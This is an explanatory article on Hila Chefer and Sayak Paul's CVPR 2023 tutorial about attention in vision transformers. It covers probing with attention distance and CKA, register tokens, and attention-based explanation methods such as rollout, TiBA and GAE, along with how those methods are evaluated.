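# "All Things ViTs": Hila Chefer and Sayak Paul's CVPR 2023 tutorial on understanding and interpreting attention in vision

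## What was the tutorial, and what does a newcomer need to know to follow it?

*All Things ViTs: Understanding and Interpreting Attention in Vision* was a three-hour tutorial on how vision transformers (ViTs) process images and how people can look inside them. Hila Chefer and Sayak Paul gave it in Vancouver on the morning of Sunday 18 June 2023, at CVPR, the largest annual conference on computer vision. A vision transformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that takes in an image instead of text. Attention, the central operation of every transformer, lets each piece of the input draw information from the other pieces. As a by-product, it produces a table of numbers recording how much each piece drew from each of the others, and the tutorial focused on what these tables can be used for.

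### The event

CVPR (2023) scheduled the tutorial as a half-day session, from 9:00 to 12:00, in room West 211 of the convention centre. One line on the tutorial's site gives the date as 18 June 2022, but this is a mistake, since the 18th was a Saturday that year. The session was hybrid, partly because visa problems kept Paul from travelling. Under the plan on the site, CVPR's *All Things ViTs* (2023), Chefer would speak in the room, and Paul and a guest speaker, Ron Mokady, would join by video. Registered attendees elsewhere could watch over Zoom and type in questions.

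Chefer was affiliated with Tel Aviv University and Google. She was doing her doctorate under Lior Wolf, and had worked with him on methods for explaining a transformer's predictions. She had also co-written Attend-and-Excite, a technique meant to keep image generators from leaving out things the prompt asks for. Paul, who was more of an implementer, worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and maintains much of the software for running them. According to Analytics Vidhya's 2023 speaker biography, *Sayak Paul*, he was on the team behind Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, and liked implementing research ideas and writing up the details. He had already done this for vision transformers in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), which implements several analysis tools as a worked example for the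 Keras software library. Mokady worked on editing images through their text prompts, which he and his colleagues did using attention.

In the abstract on the conference's site, Chefer and Paul argued that as attention spreads from language into vision and speech, researchers need tools for understanding it, for the sake of "better and more responsible use". No unit of the outline is specifically about responsible use, but such tools can support it indirectly. Someone who can see which parts of an image a classifier relied on has a chance of noticing when it relied on the wrong ones, if the explanation is correct.

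The abstract lists three subjects. The first, representation probing, means measuring what a trained network has encoded at each layer, and here it included a comparison with convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision. The second, interpretability, meant using attention to explain a single prediction, after a short history of the field. The third, attention-based semantic guidance, meant adjusting the attention inside an image generator so that the picture fits the text better. Mokady's talk belonged to this third part. The site's outline puts interpretation before probing, and the image-generation material is under the heading "Leveraging Attention as Explanation", which is confusing because the purpose there is to change an image.

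The site lists seven papers as references, and four of them were co-written by at least one of the three speakers. Attendees therefore learned several of these methods from the people who built them, who could explain the details well but were probably less likely to point out where the methods fail.

A different tutorial that same morning, *Vision Transformer: More Is Different*, by Dacheng Tao and three colleagues, covered how to design and train vision transformers. Four months earlier at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, *Everything You Need to Know about Transformers* (Zeng, Gong and colleagues, 2023) offered a broader four-hour course on the basic architecture, training, multimodal learning and robotics. Only the last of its five lectures, by Ellie Pavlick, was about probing what a trained network has captured.

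The most similar tutorial came later, from language research. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) was a three-hour tutorial given that March at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. It began with the pitfalls of methods that ignore a network's architecture, then covered measures of how tokens mix, including attention and its limitations. Most of the second half was about mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers intervene on a model's internal parts and watch what changes, in order to find the subnetwork responsible for a task. Chefer and Paul's outline has no unit on mechanistic interpretability, but it does include image generation, which neither of the other two programmes lists.

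### What is left of it

Paul's homepage links to the tutorial's site for a recording, slides and code samples, and Chefer lists the session among her recorded talks. The code is mostly Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, and has a free licence. According to Ecosyste.ms' *all-things-vits / code-samples*, one of the two contributors made 21 of the 22 commits (saved changes), and as of about 2024 the code had not changed since the year of the tutorial. Anyone running it now will probably need to install older versions of the libraries.

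The interactive demos have aged worse. *All Things ViTs* (Chefer and Paul, 2023) gathered them on one Hugging Face page, where attendees could try the methods in a browser, but two later broke. *class-attention-map* showed a runtime error in about 2024, and *Attend-and-Excite* showed one in about the spring of 2025. The second failure matters little because that demo was a copy. The original, also on Hugging Face as *AttendAndExcite*, was running when last recorded and had been updated within the preceding two months.

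Hugging Face's *CLIPGroundingExplainability* was also running in about spring 2025. It is a duplicate of Paul Hilders' demo for explaining how CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, matched the two. Hugging Face's *comparative-explainability*, which contains code for several explanation methods, sounds the most useful to a beginner. Its status in about 2024 was "sleeping", which normally means that Hugging Face has paused an idle app and will restart it for the next visitor, but doesn't prove that the app works. These statuses are all more than a year old or undated, so a visitor has to try each demo to see whether it works now.

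There is little evidence that people used the material. In about 2024 the code had 145 stars on GitHub, roughly the number of users who had bookmarked it, and 9 forks, or personal copies. An older repository of Paul's, on probing vision transformers, had 341 stars by mid-2026. A Chinese outlet, the Computer Vision Institute, reposted the abstract with the link to the code. No viewing figure for the recording, course reading list that includes the tutorial, or paper that cites it has turned up, though a thorough search might still find some. According to CVPR's programme, the previous year's tutorial on diffusion models, the image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step, had nearly 60,000 YouTube views in eight months. Mohebbi and colleagues included Chefer's 2021 paper on transformer interpretability in their reading list but not the tutorial. This may be because researchers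 tend to credit a method to its paper even when they learned it from a lecture.

According to the biography for Chefer's *Self-Flow* (2026), Chefer is now a research scientist at Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators, and was due to become an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University in October 2026. Paul is a research engineer at Hugging Face.

### Attention, one row at a time

A transformer handles its input in units called tokens. In the sentence "Dogs chase their tails", each word might be one token. Every token enters a layer as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three more vectors, called the query, key and value after terms from database search. To compute the result for one token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens. The better a token's key matches,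 the more of its value goes into the result.

To update "their", the layer takes the dot product of its query with each of the four keys. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; a high total means a good match.) The layer divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all four results. This gives four positive weights that add up to 1. The calculation below for "their" uses d = 64 and invented dot products.

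| | Dogs | chase | their | tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query of "their" | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Divided by √64 = 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after softmax | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bottom line of the example is one row of an attention map. The layer's output for "their" is 0.53 times the value of "Dogs", plus 0.07 times the value of "chase", plus 0.20 times the value of each of the other two words, so the pronoun takes in information from the noun it refers to. These numbers were chosen to illustrate the point, and rows in real models are often much harder to read. Each of the other three words has its own row, so the full map is a four-by-four table.

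Stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here QKᵀ holds all sixteen dot products, the softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V forms the weighted sums. The columns don't have to add up to 1, so a single token can have a large weight in every row.

Training depends on the division by √d. If the entries of the query and key vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows like √d as the vectors get longer. Without the division, the row above would be the softmax of 16, 0, 8 and 8, and "Dogs" would get 99.9% of the weight. When one weight is that close to 1, small changes in the inputs barely change the softmax's output, so the gradients that training relies on are close to zero.

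A layer normally does all this several times in parallel. Each parallel computation is called an attention head and has its own three matrices, so it produces its own map. Wolfe, in *Vision Transformers*, gives eight as a typical number of heads and says the layer then concatenates or averages their outputs. One head may connect pronouns with nouns, another may connect neighbouring words, and some have no pattern that a person would recognise.

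The weight of 0.53 is only one of several things that determine how much of the new "their" comes from "Dogs", so that share need not be 53%. The layer adds the attention output to the vector that "their" already had, so the old content stays in the mixture whatever the weights are. The value vectors also differ in size, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. A small network then transforms each token separately, and the next layer starts from tokens that are already blends of several words. Much of the work on explaining transformers is an attempt to deal with these complications.

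So far the queries, keys and values have all come from the same sentence, which makes this self-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. Many image generators use it to bring in the prompt. Each region of the developing picture supplies a query, and each word supplies a key and a value. With a 16-by-16 grid of regions and the prompt "Dogs chase their tails", the attention map has 256 rows and 4 columns, ignoring the extra tokens that real systems add to the prompt. The 256 numbers in the "Dogs" column, arranged back on the grid, form a heatmap of where that word influences the picture. Mokady's editing and Chefer's Attend-and-Excite both rely on such maps.

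### How an image becomes tokens

An image has no ready-made units like the words in a sentence, so a vision transformer cuts it into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Single pixels would be far too many, since a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and an attention map over them would need about 2.5 billion weights. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul use 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, so 14 patches fit along each side, for a total of 196. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which the network turns into the patch's starting vector with one matrix multiplication.

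It also adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. The attention formula itself doesn't take position into account, so shuffling the tokens leaves each one's output unchanged. Without position vectors, a face with the mouth above the eyes would be the same input as an ordinary face made of the same patches.

The model then adds one more token, the CLS token (for "classification"), which corresponds to no part of the image and brings the total to 197. It starts as the same learned vector for every image. In each layer it takes in information from the patches through attention, and after the last layer the classifier uses this one vector to decide between, say, "cat" and "dog". Some vision transformers have no CLS token and average the patch tokens instead.

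From there on, the network works as it would on a sentence, with one difference. Most language models block each word from drawing on later words, because they have to predict those, whereas in a vision transformer every patch can draw on every other from the first layer. A convolutional network, by contrast, computes each output from a small window of neighbouring pixels, so opposite corners of an image can affect each other only after several layers. Chefer and Paul describe attention as free of "modality-specific inductive biases", meaning assumptions built in for one kind of data. This is true of the attention formula but a little too strong for a whole vision transformer, since cutting a picture into square patches is already an assumption about pictures.

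A base-size vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for one photograph. Each map is a 197-by-197 table of 38,809 weights, for a total of about 5.6 million. The simplest way to visualize them is to take the CLS token's row from the last layer, drop the weight the token puts on itself, and arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14-by-14 grid over the photo. This uses one row from each of the last layer's 12 maps and none of the other 132.

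## What did it show about how vision transformers process images?

A base-size vision transformer produces 144 attention maps for one photograph, too many to learn much from by eye. The probing part of the tutorial therefore relied largely on measurements that reduce many maps, or whole layers, to a few numbers. CVPR's outline lists the "depth and breadth of attention layers" and the similarities between convolutional networks and transformers. Much of the evidence on both comes from *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), a Google study by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues on the tutorial's reference list.

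### How far attention reaches

Mean attention distance measures the distance in pixels between a patch and the patches a head attends to. For one patch, it is the sum of the distances to all patches, each multiplied by the attention weight on that patch. The measure then averages these sums over all the patches in an image, and over many images. If patches are 16 pixels wide, and a patch puts half its weight on itself and half on a patch four columns (64 pixels) away, the result is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 64 = 32 pixels. A head that spread its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image would score a little under 120 pixels.

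A patch that put all its weight on a neighbour two columns away would also score 32, so different attention patterns can get the same score. The CLS token causes another problem because it has no location. The code that Roy Gosthipaty and Paul published leaves it out without rescaling the other weights, so a head that puts most of its weight on the CLS token gets a low score and looks local.

Raghu and colleagues averaged the measure over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network use only local information. In the highest layers, every head drew on the whole image.

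Those models had trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. The team also trained its large and huge models (ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, where the number is the patch width) only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Their lowest layers then didn't learn to attend locally, and they classified images much less accurately. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn local heads from ImageNet alone, and performed about equally well with either dataset. Raghu and colleagues concluded that using local information early is probably important for good performance, and that a big transformer needs a lot of data to learn what a convolutional network has built in. The results fit this conclusion, but they only show a correlation between local heads and good performance.

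Roy Gosthipaty and Paul seem to have found the opposite. When they compared base-size models on 1,000 images, pretraining on a larger dataset gave more global attention. The two results needn't conflict, since Raghu and colleagues' finding concerns the lowest layers of much bigger models, trained on different data. But they don't support a general rule that more data makes attention either more local or more global. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul also found less global attention in a transformer that had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

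### Comparing layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether two networks represent images in the same way, which attention distance can't show. It compares how each layer groups a set of images. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron doesn't work, because neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, and the layers may differ in size.

Run the same m images through both layers, and record the outputs in matrices X and Y, with one row per image. Subtract each neuron's average over the images. Then K = XXᵀ is an m-by-m table of how similar each pair of images is according to the first layer, and L = YYᵀ is the same for the second. The formula is

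CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is here the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables, divided by (m − 1)². The divisor cancels in the fraction. A CKA of 1 means the two tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Suppose three layers, each with a single neuron, process four photographs, of a dog, a wolf, a truck and a bus. The first layer outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 and the second outputs 5, 5, 1, 1. Both separate animals from vehicles, so their CKA is 1 even though the numbers differ. The third outputs 1, −1, 1, −1, perhaps because the dog and the truck are in sunlight, and its CKA with either of the others is 0.

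Raghu and colleagues compared four vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14) with two ResNets (ResNet50x1 and ResNet152x2), which are standard convolutional networks. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, and early layers differed greatly from late ones. The transformers were much more uniform, with high similarity between lower and higher layers. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, so the transformer needed fewer layers to reach a similar representation. The last third of the transformer resembled no part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on the CLS token.

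To test whether global attention explained the difference, the team compared each of several groups of heads from the transformer's first block with the early ResNet layers. Similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as attention distance grew.

Raghu and colleagues caution that CKA reduces a comparison to a single number, and that finer methods may find differences it misses. For example, two layers that both separate animals from vehicles can get a high CKA score even if only one of them separates two breeds of dog, because the big differences between images dominate both layers' tables of image similarities.

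### What the skip connections carry

The uniformity comes from the skip connections, which carry a token's old vector past each attention step and each small network and add it back afterwards. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, where z is the vector on the skip connection, f(z) is what the step adds, and the bars denote a vector's length, or norm. If z has length 6 and f(z) has length 2, the ratio is 3 and most of the result comes from the old vector.

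The ratios were higher throughout ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet, and they changed abruptly about halfway through the network. In the first half, the CLS token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed a lot, and in the second half this reversed. The patches apparently exchange information first, and the CLS token collects the result later.

The team then trained several transformers from scratch, each without skip connections in one chosen block. In each, the layers before that block had little similarity to those after it. This is better evidence than the ratios because the researchers removed the suspected cause and the uniformity broke at that point. Removing the connections from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

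The tutorial linked skip connections to robustness, meaning how well a model copes with damaged or unusual images. Paul's earlier paper with Chen, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), compared vision transformers with BiT, a scaled-up ResNet with similar pretraining. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, ViT-L/16 had a mean corruption error of 45, against 58 for a BiT model with more parameters. The paper also cites earlier work in which transformers still worked after almost any single layer was removed. Skip connections would explain that, since tokens can bypass the missing layer. The link to robustness is a reasonable guess, but neither this paper nor Raghu and colleagues' study tested it. Paul and Chen credit pretraining and self-attention for the result on corrupted images, and Raghu and colleagues' 4% figure doesn't measure robustness.

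Laying an attention map over a photograph assumes that a patch's token in the last layer still relates to that patch after many layers of mixing. Raghu and colleagues found that this was mostly true in transformers with a CLS token. Away from the edges, a token in the final block was most similar to the input patch at its own location. This correspondence was much weaker in models that average their patch tokens instead of using a CLS token.

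### The maps on display

CaiT, a vision transformer that Facebook researchers published in 2021, builds the division between early and late layers into its design. The patches go through many layers without a CLS token. The token is added only for the last two layers, where it takes in information from the patches while they stay fixed. In these layers, which use what is called class attention, each head's map has only one row, containing the CLS token's attention weights for the patches and itself. The tutorial's *class-attention-map* demo on Hugging Face displayed these rows as heatmaps.

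The most striking attention maps came from DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. In the last layer of a DINO model, the CLS token's attention often traces the outline of the main object, although the training data didn't mark where objects were.

Paul had already worked with these maps in *Probing ViTs*, the code project behind his Keras example. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul rebuilt DINO and two families of supervised models in TensorFlow, loaded the published weights and checked that the accuracies matched. The supervised ViT-B/16's heatmaps showed the objects less clearly than DINO's. This was a judgement by eye on a few images, and they used DINO for their heatmap example because its maps looked better. A beginner could easily have concluded that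 attention maps are normally this clear.

### Stray patches and registers

Three months after the tutorial, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported isolated bright spots, often in empty background, in the attention maps of DINO's successor DINOv2, the supervised DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images. DINO was an exception, as its maps lacked these spots. In the largest DINOv2 model, the tokens at the spots had norms about ten times the usual size and made up 2.37% of all patches. These tokens emerged around the middle layers, and only after a third of training.

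These outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A simple classifier trained to predict a token's position from its vector was right 42% of the time for normal tokens and 23% for outliers. But when Darcet and colleagues used a single token to identify the aircraft model in a photograph, outliers gave 79% accuracy and normal tokens 17%. They propose that the network finds patches that add little, such as another square of plain sky, and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

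Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training, which gave the model somewhere else to store information. They discarded the registers at the output. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and four registers add less than 2% to the computation. With registers, a method that finds objects from DINOv2's features without labels located 55% of objects in one benchmark, up from 35%. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers on the same test.

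This meant training the model again, which is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way around it. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. Their method adds one blank token to a finished model, copies those neurons' highest activations to it and sets them to zero everywhere else. The outlier moves to the new token. Just switching the neurons off cost OpenCLIP about 20% of its accuracy, so the model does need the storage. For the large DINOv2 model, they report these results:

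| | No registers | Trained registers | Register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Objects located, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Overlap of attention map with object (%) | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Pixels correctly marked as object or background (%) | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

The untrained register locates objects nearly as well as trained ones do. In the last two rows, though, trained registers gave the best score on one measure of map quality and the worst on the other, so a map that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily match the object better.

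Work from 2026 suggests that the choice between trained and untrained registers depends on whether the model already exists. *ViT-5* (2026), a proposed update of the standard architecture, includes four trained registers by default. SigLIP2, a widely used image-and-text model, was released without registers, and *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports unusually severe outliers in it. Applying untrained registers once left a second set of outliers, so the researchers applied the method again.

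What registers store is less clear. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a network to rebuild photographs from the tokens of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. When they swapped in the registers from a recoloured version of a photograph, the colours of the rebuilt image shifted. Registers alone produced some colour and texture but few recognisable objects. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, instead associate registers with high-level concepts and outliers with texture. But they studied the small DINOv2 model, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found no real outliers in that model. The "outliers" Varma, Rufail and colleagues describe may therefore be ordinary patches with slightly larger norms.

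Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated much of the original register study. They confirmed its main results for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found outliers in small models, and more of them in a base-size OpenCLIP model than in a huge one. In the large DINOv2 model, some bright spots in the attention map had ordinary norms, so checking norms won't catch every one. The team considers the cause still unknown.

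In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the outliers are a symptom of a wider tendency to store the image's meaning in the background. They checked how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lay inside the box around the main object. This happened 68% of the time for a ResNet, using its averaged features in place of a CLS token. For a supervised vision transformer it was 43%, or 42% with registers, and even for DINO it was only 45%. The results show that a patch's token can carry information about an object elsewhere in the image. They don't show that DINO's attention maps are wrong, because the test measures similarity between vectors, not attention weights.

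A bright patch on a raw attention map means that the CLS token drew on the token at that position, which may no longer describe what is visible there. If the patch is in empty sky and disappears when a register is added, the model was probably using that token for storage. A few such patches can also stretch the colour scale until the rest of the map looks blank, so the dark areas aren't informative either.

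## How can attention be turned into an explanation of a prediction?

Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a cat, and a vision transformer classifies it as "dog". The last layer's attention maps show which tokens the CLS token attended to, but the maps are the same whether we want to explain why the model chose "dog" or why it also gave "cat" some probability. The layer's heads also often attend to different tokens, and each token already mixes information from other tokens.

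In 2019, language researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace said in *Attention is not Explanation* that it can mislead. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that attention scores don't always correlate with gradient-based measures of importance or with how the model behaves. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

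In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argue that attention weights reflect only one aspect of a transformer, and even of a single head, because they are computed from the queries and keys and leave out the values. The methods Chefer taught at the tutorial therefore combine attention with other information.

### Rollout and Grad-CAM

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, deals with the repeated mixing. In each layer it averages the heads' maps into one map M, and adds the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to stand for the skip connection. It then multiplies the results, with the last layer on the left:

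rollout = (I + M₁₂)(I + M₁₁) … (I + M₁)

If the CLS token gives a patch a weight of 0.5 in the last layer, and that patch gave its neighbour 0.4 in the layer before, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the neighbour's score. The matrix product adds up all such routes.

Rollout gives the same map for every class. It also treats every contribution as positive, so evidence for and against the prediction adds up when it should cancel out. Chefer and colleagues found that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

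Grad-CAM, an older method for convolutional networks, distinguishes between classes. It uses gradients, which measure how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if a number inside the network rose slightly. To apply it to a vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues treated each attention head's CLS row in the last layer as a small image. Grad-CAM weights each image by its average gradient, adds the images together and drops negative values. The resulting map leaves out all the earlier layers.

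### TiBA and GAE

TiBA is the tutorial's short name for the method in Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2020 paper. Like rollout, it multiplies maps across layers, but it builds each map from gradients and relevance scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes the scores by starting with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passing it backwards. At each step, LRP divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays constant. For example, if a neuron's value of 4 came from inputs contributing 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25% of its relevance.

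In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues had already applied LRP to transformers to find out which heads mattered. They traced relevance only as far as the heads, not back to the input.

Skip connections make it harder to propagate relevance all the way back through the network. If the two branches of a skip connection contribute 1,000 and −999 to a value of 1, LRP gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. These still add up to 1, but they are far larger than the other relevances. Attention causes a different problem because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, so LRP's basic rule doesn't preserve the total relevance. TiBA rescales the relevance at both kinds of step, which restores the total and keeps either branch's share from becoming too large.

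Each layer's map is then

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A contains the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights, R contains the weights' relevances, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. TiBA multiplies the maps across layers, takes the CLS token's row, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then simplified this. Their newer method, GAE, uses the attention weights themselves in place of the LRP relevances:

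Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

R is now a running relevance map that starts as the identity, and each layer updates it in turn. Since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, this is still rollout's product, but with better maps. GAE is also much easier to implement than LRP, which needs a custom version of every layer, because GAE only has to record the attention maps and their gradients.

In the example below, two heads attend to a dog patch and a cat patch. For simplicity, every attention weight has a gradient for "dog" of +1 in head 1 and −1 in head 2.

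| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Plain mean, as in rollout | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 times +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 times −1, negatives set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, as in GAE | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The plain mean gives both patches the same score, while GAE gives the dog patch nine times the score of the cat patch. If the gradients for "cat" have the opposite signs, GAE gives the dog patch 0.05 and the cat patch 0.45 for that class.

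GAE discards head 2, although a head that counts against "dog" also helps explain the model's score. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) presents BiCAM, a method that keeps such evidence. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marks the elephant in red and the zebra in blue when the class is "tusker", and reverses the colors when the class is "zebra".

GAE also handles cross-attention, for which TiBA had no rule. For a model that answers questions about pictures, GAE keeps one relevance map within the text, one within the image and one for each direction between them. The first two start as the identity, because each token at first contains only itself, and the other two start at zero. When a word attends to an image region, the word's token already contains information from other words, and the region's token contains information from other regions. GAE therefore multiplies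 the gradient-weighted cross-attention by the relevance accumulated on both sides, rescaled so that a token's own content counts as much as its context. It also updates the map within the text, since the image tokens may already contain information from other words.

### The results in 2021

Chefer and colleagues tested the methods on a base-size vision transformer in two ways. In the perturbation test, they masked increasing portions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and recorded the classifier's accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant pixels are masked first (positive perturbation) and only slightly when the least relevant are masked first (negative perturbation). A good method therefore has a small area under the accuracy curve in the positive test and a large area in the negative test.

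The segmentation test treats the heatmap as an outline of the object and compares it with outlines that people drew on 4,276 images. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background.

| | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) |
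|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| TiBA | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

TiBA beat Grad-CAM by a large margin in the perturbation tests, but it beat rollout by only about one point in the negative test. Chefer and colleagues describe its lead in these tests as large. Most of TiBA's advantage seems to come from combining gradients with relevance rather than from tracing the mixing through the layers. A version that used only the last layer scored 18.01, 52.43 and 59.93, which beats rollout on two of the three measures.

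GAE's scores are so close to TiBA's that Chefer and colleagues concluded LRP was unnecessary. GAE's clearest gain was on DETR, an object detector that uses cross-attention. When the researchers turned the heatmaps into outlines of the detected objects, GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for an adapted TiBA and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable scores, they had to count a 20% overlap as a match, instead of the usual 50%, and leave out small objects.

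### What makes a good explanation?

Chefer and Paul closed the tutorial with three open questions, the hardest of which is what makes an explanation good. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it convinces people. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leads, a heatmap that outlines the dog is plausible but not faithful.

It isn't obvious whether an ideal faithful map would cover the whole object or only the few details that decided the prediction. Chefer, Gur and Wolf raised this problem in 2020, and it affects the scores. Su and Luo compared rollout with an LRP-based method that, from their description, is TiBA. In their perturbation test TiBA was more faithful (0.340 against 0.269), but it overlapped much less with the objects in ImageNet (0.203 against 0.360), whereas in 2021 it had overlapped more than rollout. Different cut-offs probably explain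 much of this reversal. In 2021, a pixel counted as highlighted if it scored above the map's average, but Su and Luo required it to score above the midpoint of the map's range. With their cut-off, on average 91% of the area that TiBA highlighted lay on the object, but it covered only 22% of the object. Such a map may still explain the prediction well, even though it outlines the object poorly.

The perturbation test has its own flaw, since the classifier was not trained on half-masked photographs. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) masked or blurred random pixels, and classifiers changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the explanation found the important pixels, or only that the altered image no longer resembles the training images. Deleting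 pixels often failed to distinguish real explanation methods from random maps.

They propose repainting the pixels instead. If the classifier's first choice is "dog" and its second is "cat", an image generator paints a cat into the patches that the explanation marked as most relevant. The explanation gets credit only if the classifier switches to "cat". This changed the rankings of explanation methods. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first in the older tests, while Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad, did best in the new one. Cohen and colleagues also report that, overall, their rankings agree better with people's preferences.

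Repainting is an improvement because it keeps the images more natural, but agreement with people is mainly evidence that an explanation is plausible. To check that the repainted area caused the class to change, the test also multiplies each success by a weight, but it computes that weight with the explanation method being tested. A method that returned the same map for every image would get full weight whenever the class changed.

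*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the network. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean an identical order. On a standard vision transformer, the highest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the box around the object 93% of the time. On EfficientViT-B2, which replaces the softmax with a formula that needs less computation, this dropped to 55%, below the 61% for random points.

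Random points do that well because the box usually takes up much of the image, so high scores on this test mean little. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines for six of the methods, none put more than 60% of its map's total on the object. Rollout's maps were the most stable on the standard transformer, barely changing when the image changed slightly, but they were nearly flat and hit the box only 64% of the time. One common measure of faithfulness, at close to its default settings, scored every method near zero, so it couldn't separate them. The benchmark didn't include TiBA or GAE.

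One response is to train a network to do well on the tests. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer directly on how the classifier's confidence changes as pixels are removed or restored. With three extra adjustment steps for each image, it beat all eight rival methods in the 2021 positive and negative tests on ViT-B/16, and its maps follow the edges of objects closely. On ViT-B/32, one rival did slightly better in the negative test when the methods had to explain the correct class. But the explainer is built on DINOv3, a different vision transformer, so some of the detail in its maps may come from DINOv3's ability to locate object edges rather than from what the classifier used. Schinagl and colleagues call their training measures proxies for explanation quality.

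None of these scores measures whether heatmaps help people with a task, such as catching a classifier's mistakes. Neither the August 2026 benchmark nor Su and Luo's evaluation included human participants.

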